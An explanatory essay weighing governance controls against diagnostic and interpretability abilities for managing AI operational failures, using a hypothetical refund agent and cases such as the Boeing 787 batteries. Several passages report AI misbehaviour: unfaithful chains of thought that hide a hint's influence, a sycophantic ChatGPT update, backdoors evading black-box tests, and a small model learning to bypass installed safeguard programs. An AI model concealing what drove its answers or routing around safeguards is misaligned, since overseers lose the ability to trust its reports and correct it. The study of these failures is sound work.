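# Can governance alone manage the operational risk of AI systems whose failures cannot be diagnosed?

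## What governance does and what diagnosis adds

Operational risk is the risk that an organisation loses money or does harm because something goes wrong in how it runs. The most settled definition comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on how much capital a bank must hold, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". For AI, it means the risk of loss or harm when a system fails in ordinary use, such as when a chatbot quotes a price that does not exist, or a credit model turns away good borrowers after a data feed changes format. Deliberate use of the system for fraud is a different problem.

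Software failures have always been an operational risk for firms. Large neural networks make this risk harder to manage because firms often cannot find out why a failure happened. FINOS's *Lack of Explainability*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, lists "undiagnosed failures" among the consequences of using models whose workings nobody can follow.

Governance is the set of policies, roles, approvals, limits, reviews, audits and incident procedures by which an organisation directs its use of AI. Diagnosis is finding out what caused a failure well enough to choose a repair and predict its effect. This doesn't always require understanding the inside of the model. For example, an engineer who knows that a stale document caused a wrong answer has diagnosed the failure.

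### From failure to repair

Soundly repairing an AI system after a failure takes six steps: detecting that the system has gone wrong, containing the harm, localising the fault to a component, explaining how that component produced the failure, correcting the fault, and verifying that the correction worked and broke nothing else.

Security teams already divide incidents along similar lines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats detection, containment, root-cause analysis, eradication and recovery as separate tasks. A further function, Govern, covers the strategy, expectations and policy behind them. The guide addresses cyberattacks, where there is usually something foreign to remove, such as malware or a hijacked account.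 A misbehaving AI system may contain nothing foreign, so the parallel is weakest for root-cause analysis and eradication, the steps that matter most here.

A policy can require all six steps, but it can ensure only some of them. For detection, it can specify who monitors which figures and what level triggers an alarm, provided the system keeps logs and somebody knows what the right output would have been. Policy is best suited to containment, through measures such as a spending cap, a rule that a person must approve large payments, or a named manager with authority to switch the system off. These measures require a working switch, but nobody has to know what caused the failure.

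A policy can demand a report within five days that locates a failure and explains its root cause, but it cannot supply the record of the failed run, the means to run it again, or a person who can interpret the result. Where those are missing, the report will probably still be written, but it will contain a guess. Management can order a rollback (a return to an earlier version) without any explanation, but removing a cause requires knowing what it is. A rule can also forbid release until the fix has been verified by tests, but somebody still has to build tests that would catch the new fault. Neel Somani, writing on interpretability research, calls the technical side of this "debuggability".

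Restoring service need not wait for a diagnosis. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who run its services, advises them to get the system working before looking for the cause of a major outage. It also allows for saving logs along the way, which matters more than usual with AI systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that some of the best evidence, including the exact text assembled for the model and the model's internal activity, exists only briefly and that systems rarely store it. A hasty restart can therefore stop the harm but destroy the evidence needed to explain it.

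Detecting a problem is different from diagnosing its cause, though the two are easy to confuse. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI needs diagnostic intelligence*, an opinion piece by the data scientist Rashmi Choudhary, gives a hypothetical example in which a delivery firm's predicted arrival times start to swing wildly. The monitor catches the problem at once, and the engineers retrain the model because they assume it has gone stale. Days later they discover that the real cause was a change in how an outside map provider encodes its data.

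The gap between governance and diagnosis also bothers practitioners. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on NIST workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant complained that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly.

### Three depths, and who can reach them

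The shallowest level of diagnosis examines the system around the model: the data, the stored documents, the prompts (written instructions sent to the model with each request), the tools the model can use, and the ordinary software that connects them. Faults in these parts are familiar, and an engineer can test for them by swapping one part at a time.

The next level down is the model's behaviour under varied inputs. The investigator changes one part of the input and observes the output, without looking inside the model. This can establish when a failure occurs, which is often enough to predict and block it. It does not reveal the mechanism, and it can miss a failure whose trigger nobody thinks to try. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work by Casper and colleagues as showing that such methods are unreliable for finding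 backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a hidden trigger is present.

The deepest level is the internals, which are the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the network computes for a particular input). Interpretability is the study of these inner workings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, follows IBM in distinguishing interpretability from explainability, the ability to give a person reasons for an output. A firm can have a plausible reason for every output and still have no idea how the system works internally.

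How deep an investigation can go depends on who conducts it. A developer trains the model, and a deployer puts it to use, either through a vendor's interface or by running open weights (weights the developer has published) on its own machines.

| | Surrounding system | Behaviour under varied inputs | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own products; a customer's prompts, documents and tool logs only if the customer shares them | Any version it has kept | Weights, activations, training data |
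| Deployer using a vendor's interface | Everything on its own side | Only versions the vendor still offers | Usually nothing |
| Deployer hosting open weights | Everything | A version that stays fixed until the deployer changes it | Weights and activations, but often no training data |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common position to be that of a deployer who has logs but no weights, and they consider this the position from which incidents are most often first noticed. So the people who first notice a failure tend to be unable to inspect the model's internals. The developer can inspect them, but may know little about how a customer uses the model unless the customer reports back. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees all of a complex system's behaviour and risks.

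(The labels in this literature are a trap. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, "grey-box" access means logs, prompts and tool records without the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* the same word means partial access to those internals.)

### Why there is no faulty line to find

Ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote. If a refund is due within 30 days and a programmer typed 300, an engineer can find the line, correct it, and predict with fair confidence what else the fix will affect.

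A neural network runs on code too, but the code mostly specifies how to multiply and add. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of them, which an automatic procedure adjusted in small steps to make the outputs fit the training examples better. Nobody wrote a rule for refunds, and whatever leads the network to grant one is generally spread across many weights. Those weights also help produce unrelated behaviour, so changing them may break something else.

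Secrecy is only part of the reason these failures cannot be diagnosed. Someone with the model's weights can read them exactly, rerun the computation and intervene in it at any point. They have a complete specification of the mechanism, but not a description that would help them choose a repair.

Many current systems write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but these steps may not reveal why a system failed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought explains an output only if it identifies the factors that actually caused that output, and presents evidence that chains of thought often fail to do this. In one experiment cited there, Chen and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that suggested an answer. The models usually adopted that answer, though they would often have answered differently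 without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% (both models date from early 2025).

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. They found some features that worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that did the addition. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model gave the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying, without mentioning the lookup.

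The size of the problem is less certain than its existence. Barez and colleagues note Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint experiments can overstate it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 open-weight models, in which measured faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was more closely related to training method than to model size. An investigator can therefore use a stated reason as a lead but still has to test it.

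### The wrong refunds

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent on a vendor's model, through the vendor's interface. The agent follows a prompt the retailer wrote, looks up policies in a document store, and issues refunds through a payment tool. Policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the finance team notices that the agent has been granting refunds 60 and 80 days after delivery.

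The retailer stops the losses within minutes by routing every refund to a member of staff. It also copies the traces, which are the stored records of each run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and versions. Nobody knows why the losses began, and at least four causes would have produced the same spreadsheet.

The cause may be last year's Christmas policy, which allowed 90 days, if it is still in the document store and the agent's search has started returning it. An engineer can test this by replaying the conversations that went wrong with the current policy in its place and everything else unchanged. If the wrong refunds stop, and if putting the old policy into conversations that went right makes them go wrong, the old policy is the cause. The engineer can then delete it and put expiry dates on the other documents.

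A colleague may instead have edited the prompt to ask for generosity towards unhappy customers. The version history will show the edit, and a replay with the previous wording will show whether the edit mattered. The retailer can easily restore the old wording, but the colleague presumably had a reason for the change, so the retailer should check that the old complaints do not come back.

The vendor may also have updated the model. The retailer can test for this by running the same conversations, with the same prompt and documents, on the previous version. If the update is the cause, the retailer can stay on that version while it adapts its prompt or presses the vendor for a fix. But vendors withdraw versions, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that some updates are silent, which leaves an outsider unable to reproduce an earlier run. The only decent test left is then to give the current model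 conversations from before the trouble and see whether it grants requests that the old one refused. This works only if the traces contain everything the model received, including the retrieved text.

Suppose that none of these swaps makes any difference. The model may have learned in training to give way when, for example, a customer mentions illness. Google tells its engineers to look for the most recent change to a system, including changes in configuration and in the type of load. The tendency may have shown up only now because the retailer began selling mobility aids that month and far more of its customers mention illness. Comparing the model's responses in pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the customer mentions illness would expose the tendency. The retailer can then program the payment tool to reject any refund after day 30, whatever the model outputs. This prevents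 late refunds, but the tendency remains and may next lead the model to waive fees or promise replacements. To remove it, the vendor, or a deployer with access to the weights, would have to train the model further and then check for new faults. The retailer cannot find the examples that instilled the tendency because it does not have the training data.

Rao and colleagues stress that AI outputs typically vary even when the input does not, so a single replay proves little in any of these tests. If the agent errs in 30% of runs on a given conversation, one replay has a 70% chance of being clean even if the change being tested did nothing. Ten clean replays in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time. If the agent errs in only one run out of twenty, it takes 59 clean replays in a row to bring the probability of a lucky streak below 5%.

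Some failures also need a combination of causes. Suppose the Christmas policy sat in the document store for a year without doing harm because the old model version took its date into account, but the new version does not. Either deleting the document or going back to the old model fixes the failure, so an engineer who tries only one of these will confidently report a single cause. Testing all four combinations of document and model shows that the wrong refunds occur only when the old document and the new model are present together. The retailer would sensibly delete the document, but from this diagnosis it should also expect the new model to mishandle other stale documents, which it could not predict from a cap on refunds.

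In three of the four cases, the retailer could reach a usable diagnosis without examining the model's internals, so a failure can sometimes be diagnosed even when the model is a black box. Evidence is needed to show how often the causes of real failures can be told apart this easily. A fixed check on the payment tool would have stopped the losses in all four cases, and a retailer that had installed one beforehand might never have needed to know the cause. But such a check depends on a rule that a programmer can write down. Refunds have one, unlike much of what firms now ask of AI, such as advice or summaries.

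Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether governance through limits, review, audits and the power to switch a system off can keep losses tolerable when the causes of failures stay unknown, or whether control also requires the technical ability to find and fix those causes. The second is when to build that ability, which even people who agree that diagnosis matters disagree about. A firm could wait for better interpretability and debugging tools, or it could start now to build what diagnostic capacity it can from traces, replay and people who know how to use them.

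## The case that governance can control the risk without knowing causes

People who think governance is enough mostly accept that large models are opaque. They point out that a firm wants to limit its losses, and that losses depend on more than how often the model goes wrong:

expected loss = cases × failure rate × share not caught × loss per failure

Governance can lower every factor in operational risk except the failure rate. A firm can keep some kinds of case away from the AI, have staff check its outputs, and cap the loss from any one mistake. Diagnosis mainly lowers the failure rate, by letting the firm remove the causes of failures.

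Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's refund agent handles 100,000 cases a month, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and loses $80 on each error. If none were caught, those 500 errors would cost the retailer $40,000 a month. Managers could cap the refunds that the agent may grant on its own, cutting the average loss to $40 per error, and add a review that catches 60% of the errors before the money goes out. The remaining 200 errors would cost $8,000. An engineer who instead found and fixed a cause, cutting the error rate to 0.1%, would also reduce the monthly loss to $8,000, from 100 errors at $80 each.

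On these numbers, the repair saves no more than the cap and the review, and the retailer can impose the cap the same afternoon without knowing what is wrong. Combining the repair with both controls would cut the loss to $1,600. The formula leaves out the controls' drawbacks, such as reviewers' wages and the annoyance of honest customers who wait longer for their money.

### Medicine without mechanisms

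Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients improved. Defenders of black-box systems in medicine think doctors should likewise use AI if careful testing shows that it works, even if no one can explain how.

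They also argue that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was wrong. Another plausible theory led doctors to give women with late-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, which harmed patients and used up scarce resources. Engineers know enough about bridges to explain why one will stand, but nobody knows that much about the body, so a well-run trial is often better evidence than a good explanation of how a treatment works.

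These defenders recommend a form of governance in which a hospital approves a system only for the task it was tested on, compares it with the best alternative in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keeps checking it in use. A hospital that instead insists on a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will miss more disease. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretability, reports that several authors have called such a preference a "lethal prejudice". In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses this reliance on tested performance under the name "reliabilism". Grote considers opacity a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to work on new patients or the quality of the decisions that doctors and machines make together.

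A well-known example supports both sides of the argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the data suggested that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of black boxes can answer that the network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. On this account, the remedy is to restrict the system to predictions its data can support. But someone had to notice the problem first, and the researchers did so because a second model, trained on the same patients, produced rules that a person could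 read.

Explanations added afterwards may be less useful than they seem. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a paper in which Babic, Cohen and colleagues point out that explainable AI fits a simpler function to a black box's outputs, while the black box still makes the decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that these approximations can still make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against unexplained medical AI in general.

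The comparison with drugs is weakest when an AI system changes. An aspirin tablet bought today contains the same drug that earlier patients took, but a vendor can update a model without changing its name, and the old test results then describe a different system from the one in use.

### A double standard for machines

Firms have always relied on staff whose decision-making they cannot inspect. A recruiter may be unable to say why one candidate seemed better, and the reasons people give afterwards are often rationalisations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan review evidence of such problems and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. People justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims, and nobody asks them to describe their neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls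 this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues would prefer machines to give explanations of this kind too, rather than accounts of their architecture.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the double standard argument, which Hill reduces to the premises that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if it is, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

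For operational risk, the problem is the second premise. A clerk's mind may be as opaque as a neural network, but a firm with fifty clerks has fifty different sets of bad habits. A clerk who misreads the refund policy affects about a fiftieth of the cases, and the other clerks may notice. If one model replaces all fifty, its error can affect every case of that kind at once, so the firm has more reason to understand how the model works than how a clerk thinks.

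An explanation that satisfies a customer may also be useless to an engineer who has to repair the system, because a model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer, as the experiments with hints showed.

The argument is strongest when the machine outperforms the people it replaces. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, stresses this condition in its account of research defending algorithms that are inscrutable "yet more accurate".

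Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as decisions they can justify or freedom from discrimination. There may be more direct ways to get those things. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare its approval and default rates across groups without knowing how its model works. A firm worried about losses can likewise ask why it wants an explanation, and whether a cap or a test would be cheaper.

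### Planning for failure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for controlling AI by familiar means. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Some proponents of governance doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would work. Reviewers tend to approve actions without checking them, or else slow the system down so much that a less safe competitor wins. These proponents prefer controls borrowed from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts it when some measure crosses a preset limit. The principle of "least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires. Designers can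 also make actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes. Stock markets already use circuit breakers, and added new ones in response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

In the refund case, the retailer could let the agent see only the order in question, hold each refund for a day before paying it, and switch the agent off if refunds pass a daily total. It could take these steps without knowing whether the old Christmas policy, the prompt, or the vendor caused the failure.

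Narayanan and Kapoor call the general aim resilience. They take the term from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about public policy, and they acknowledge in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

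Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives a formal argument for one of these controls, limits on access. The model concerns cyber breaches, so it bears on ordinary failures only by analogy. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d), and its expected loss is

α/(α + d) × λαθ

The fraction is the probability of a breach, and the rest is the damage, which grows with the breadth of deployment, the capability of the AI (θ), and λ, a measure of how much harm a breach can do. Security spending lowers the probability. Governance, by which Choi means controls such as access limits and data segregation, lowers λ. Capability raises the damage because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access, which the model does not establish.

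When breaches are costly enough to make security spending worthwhile, the minimum total of expected loss and security spending is α(2√(λθ) − 1). A more capable model raises both this total and the firm's productivity. If λ is greater than θ, the total rises faster than the productivity gain, so the firm does best to deploy less AI when the model improves. Lowering λ removes the problem, but many firms have not done so. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary.

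Narayanan and Kapoor concede that ordinary testing can fail when models are complex. Their example is a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital would not know when it needed the prediction. Checking what the model relied on might have caught this. They expect better methods for catching such errors, but write that "we are not there yet".

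Anyone using the expected-loss formula also needs a failure rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a later paper by Kapoor and Narayanan with Stephan Rabanser and others, criticises evaluations that reduce an agent's behaviour to a single success score. Such a score does not show whether the agent behaves consistently from run to run, fails in predictable ways, or keeps its errors within bounds. The paper proposes twelve metrics for these properties. Gilbane Advisor (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the industry lacks "good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of reliability". A firm that relies on limits and review therefore still needs to measure reliability, even if it never looks for a cause.

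### The Boeing 787 batteries

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a grounded aircraft type to fly again before anyone had found the root cause of the fault.

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same type failed. That day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive barring US airlines from flying the 787 until they had dealt with the batteries in a way the agency approved. Authorities elsewhere followed, and all 50 aircraft then in service stayed on the ground.

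In April the FAA issued a new directive letting airlines resume flights once they had installed a redesigned battery system. Boeing had improved the insulation between the battery's cells and tightened the limits on charging to make a failure less likely to start or spread. It had also put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft if a failure still occurred.

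By then the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells, which had overheated and set off its neighbours. The investigators did not know what had caused the short circuit, and they still could not say for certain in their final report in late 2014. But they did find that Boeing had not provided for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed this when it certified the aircraft. Earlier in 2014 a cell had failed in another 787, at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage appears to have stopped at that cell.

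The case is good evidence that an organisation can control a danger without finding its original cause, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any diagnosis. The investigators had located the fault and worked out how it spread, so engineers knew where to put the insulation and what the enclosure had to withstand. A steel enclosure also works whatever starts the fire, because all battery fires produce heat, smoke and gas. A language model can fail in many more ways, so its failures are harder to contain.

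The NTSB also reported that Boeing had originally predicted a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the fleet's first 100,000. That is at least 200 times the predicted rate. A firm that puts an untested failure rate into the expected-loss formula could be just as wrong.

### When failures arrive together

The $8,000 estimate for the refund agent assumed that errors arrive at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the vendor updates the model, and the agent starts getting 20% of its cases wrong. Over three days it handles 10,000 cases and makes 2,000 errors. The reviewers, who would normally catch about 30 errors in that time, work at full capacity and catch 300. The other 1,700 cost $40 each, or $68,000, compared with $800 over three ordinary days.

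The formula still works for those three days, but the share not caught has risen from 40% to 85%. Multiplying long-run averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently, and here a jump in the failure rate overwhelms the reviewers. One such update would account for about 40% of the retailer's losses for the year. The example doesn't show that the retailer should have spent its money on diagnosis instead, since a repair made beforehand would not have prevented a new fault. Without the cap and the reviewers, the same update would have cost $160,000.

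Computer security teams already face this kind of overload. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 66% of security operations teams could not keep pace with their alerts. Reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in highly consequential work, which would give institutions time to adapt. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption does little to protect a single firm, because a system introduced over five years can still fail in an afternoon. Many firms may fail together if they depend on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attackers could exploit one model's weakness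 in every application built on it, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A faulty update could spread as widely without any attacker.

Limits and review also depend on somebody noticing the failures. A refund granted on day 60 shows up in the accounts, but if the agent wrongly refuses refunds, many customers will give up and shop elsewhere. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar contrast between self-driving cars and social media. People can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, and by the essay's account neither the market nor regulators have dealt with it adequately. Much of the advice that chatbots give is closer to social media, because its failures are harder to notice.

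Caps, like the fixed check on the payment tool, suit refunds better than work such as drafting contracts, where one bad clause might cost nothing or ruin the company. A retailer can also credit a customer it wrongly refused, but some losses, such as the harm to a patient whose sepsis a hospital missed, cannot be undone.

Defenders of governance argue, with good reason, that the retailer should never have run the bad update on 10,000 cases. If the retailer had first tried the new version on 5% of them, the agent would have made about 100 errors in three days. Even if reviewers had missed every error, the loss would have been $4,000.

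A stop rule would help if the update reached every case at once. Suppose reviewers check a random 100 of every 1,000 cases and halt the agent if they find five or more errors. If reviewers recognise the errors they see, a false alarm would occur about once in 6,000 samples at the usual failure rate of 0.5%. If the rate rose to 20%, the first sample would almost certainly stop the agent, which would take about seven hours and cost at most $8,000. The rule would require 10,000 checks a month and enough spare staff to handle some 3,300 cases a day while the agent is off.

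Some regulators already accept broadly similar safeguards from firms that cannot explain their models. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes going further by requiring a certificate for each deployment, which the certifying authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident. This proposal has no record of results.

These measures would have cut the $68,000 loss to a fraction of its size without anyone learning what was wrong with the update. But staged release requires the retailer to control which version it runs, and some vendors change their models without notice. A stop rule works even then, but it leaves the agent switched off. Unless the retailer can roll back to the earlier version, someone has to decide when the new one is safe to turn on again, and passing a set of tests is reassuring only if the tests include whatever triggered the failure.

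## The case that governance fails without the ability to diagnose

After a stop rule halts the refund agent, somebody has to repair it or decide that it is safe to switch on again. Neel Somani, an independent researcher in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended), argued in early 2026 that most organisations using AI can do neither reliably. Space Coast Daily's *Neel Somani* (2026) argues, in terms meant for executives, that a firm can pass an audit and still be unable to fix its system when it fails, and The Signal's *Neel Somani* makes the same case. Both features read as promotion and neither quotes a critic, so they don't establish whether Somani is right.

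Somani is concerned with two risks. A hidden failure mode is a fault that testing before release does not bring out. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering users extravagantly and urging them to act on impulse. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that OpenAI had tested the update, yet the problem came to light only through users' reports. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the moral of the story.)

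Intervention fragility is the risk that a repair will break something else. A bank might adjust a fraud model to stop it blocking honest customers who travel, and find months later that the model no longer detects stolen cards used abroad.

Somani's case against relying on governance comes down to four claims:

1. Some failures will appear only once a system is in use.
2. A firm cannot reliably repair such a failure without knowing what caused it.
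3. Finding the cause and checking the repair take three technical abilities: localisation, intervention and certification.
4. Policies, reviews and audits do not supply those abilities.

### Failures that appear only in use

Some failures escape testing, as they did with Epic's sepsis tool. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black box will behave without further assumptions. If the retailer runs 3,000 test conversations without an error, it can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but only for ones like those it tested.

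In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) explains why the problem grows as people rely on more systems they do not understand. Using answers that work before anybody knows why they work builds up what he calls intellectual debt. Defenders of black boxes in medicine often cite aspirin, which Zittrain counts as a debt that lasted about a century, until researchers could explain how the drug worked.

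Zittrain does not think all such debt is bad. It would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism, and nobody needs a theory of why a computer-generated pizza recipe tastes good. But without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways that no person would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. The students set out to fool the classifier, but they exposed a weakness that its good record on ordinary photographs had hidden.

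Systems can also fail in combination. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked into an unremarkable used book about flies, which two sellers on Amazon were offering for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller was setting its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other was setting its own at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

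A $40 book would pass $1.7 million after 45 rounds. Neither rule would have worried a reviewer who saw it alone.

Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can see which ones most need investigating. Keeping such a record is a form of governance, and a firm could do it for its own systems.

### Whether a repair needs an explanation

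According to The Signal, an organisation whose AI makes a serious error has to accept the flaw, attempt a risky modification or abandon the system. These options leave out the easy cases. When the refund agent was following last year's Christmas policy, an engineer fixed it by deleting a document, without having to explain the model. Eisen worked out the cause of the runaway book prices from the prices alone, without seeing either seller's software.

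We may be able to repair a system, and even the model inside it, without being able to explain the model. A vendor can train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, then test whether the failure has gone, without knowing which weights produced it.

Casper and colleagues warn that repairs of this kind, which train a model on examples of a failure, may not fix the underlying problem, may need a great many examples, and may introduce new faults. They cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid language models' safety training. The safety training had apparently suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing its cause.

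Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, ran into a related problem in a model with only about 8,000 weights. One of the model's tasks was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. Somani replaced some of its attention heads (the components that control which earlier words the model draws on) with short, readable programs, then trained the model further to restore its performance. The model answered correctly again, but it had learned to bypass the programs. When he changed the training so that each replaced head mattered, a different head later in the model began doing the work, and he had to replace that one as well.

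An engineer who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the new parts were working. This may not matter to a firm that only wants correct quotation marks, but it matters a great deal if the new part is a safeguard, because the model may not use it in a case that the tests do not cover.

Whether engineers need to look inside the model therefore depends on the fault. Replay and retesting are enough when swapping a document, a prompt or a version makes the failure come and go. Examining the model's internals becomes useful when several explanations fit everything engineers can observe from outside. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* gives this as one of its main reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

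Examining a model's internals may not yet provide that kind of help. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work on the inner mechanisms of AI have failed to provide insight into its behaviour. If they are right, a firm that insisted on tracing every fault to a mechanism inside the model would repair very little.

### Localisation, intervention and certification

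Somani's name for what firms lack is debuggability, and he sets a high standard for it.

Localisation means finding the mechanism that causes a behaviour, rather than one that merely tends to be active at the same time. An investigator has to ask whether the behaviour can occur while the mechanism is inactive, and whether the mechanism can be active without the behaviour occurring. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, gives a clear example. The researchers trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to analyse. In the most interpretable models, they found a small circuit that registers which quotation mark opened a piece of text and copies it at the end. But they had to train these models from scratch, and forcing more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable.

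Intervention means changing the mechanism so that the unwanted behaviour stops and nothing else changes. The Signal describes a hypothetical bank that finds the circuit behind its false fraud alerts, modifies it, and proves mathematically that the change creates no weakness in other types of transaction. It gives no example of a real bank doing this. Somani's own intervention was more modest. After seeing the small model bypass his programs, he ran a larger experiment in which he froze every weight outside the programs he installed. This prevented further training from creating new ways round the programs, but also from removing any that already existed.

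Certification means proving that something holds for every input in a stated set. Call the set D, the circuit's choice of quotation mark C(x), and the choice made by a simple reference program P(x). A piece of software called a solver then searches for

an x in D such that C(x) ≠ P(x)

If the solver proves that no such x exists, the circuit matches the program on all of D. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

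Somani did this on a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit matched the reference program on all 1,280 prompts in the set D. He also proved that each of the circuit's three connections was necessary for at least some prompts, that irrelevant changes to a prompt made no difference, and that small disturbances inside the model could not change its choice.

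The last proof is simple enough to follow. The model gives each quotation mark a score, which is a weighted sum of its final internal numbers. Let m be the gap between the scores of the right mark and the wrong one, and let S be the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If a disturbance shifts each internal number by at most ε, the gap shrinks by at most εS. The choice is therefore safe whenever

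m > εS

With ε set at 0.01, every prompt passed. The least secure of them would have withstood shifts of up to about 0.015.

### How far the proofs reach

Somani states the limits of his proofs. They apply to a model he rebuilt to make proof possible, removing or replacing some standard components, because attempts to verify circuits in the model as trained had failed. They cover 1,280 prompts about quotation marks, and he reports a counterexample outside that set. Matching square and curly brackets requires the same procedure with different symbols, but the only exact circuit he found for it used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

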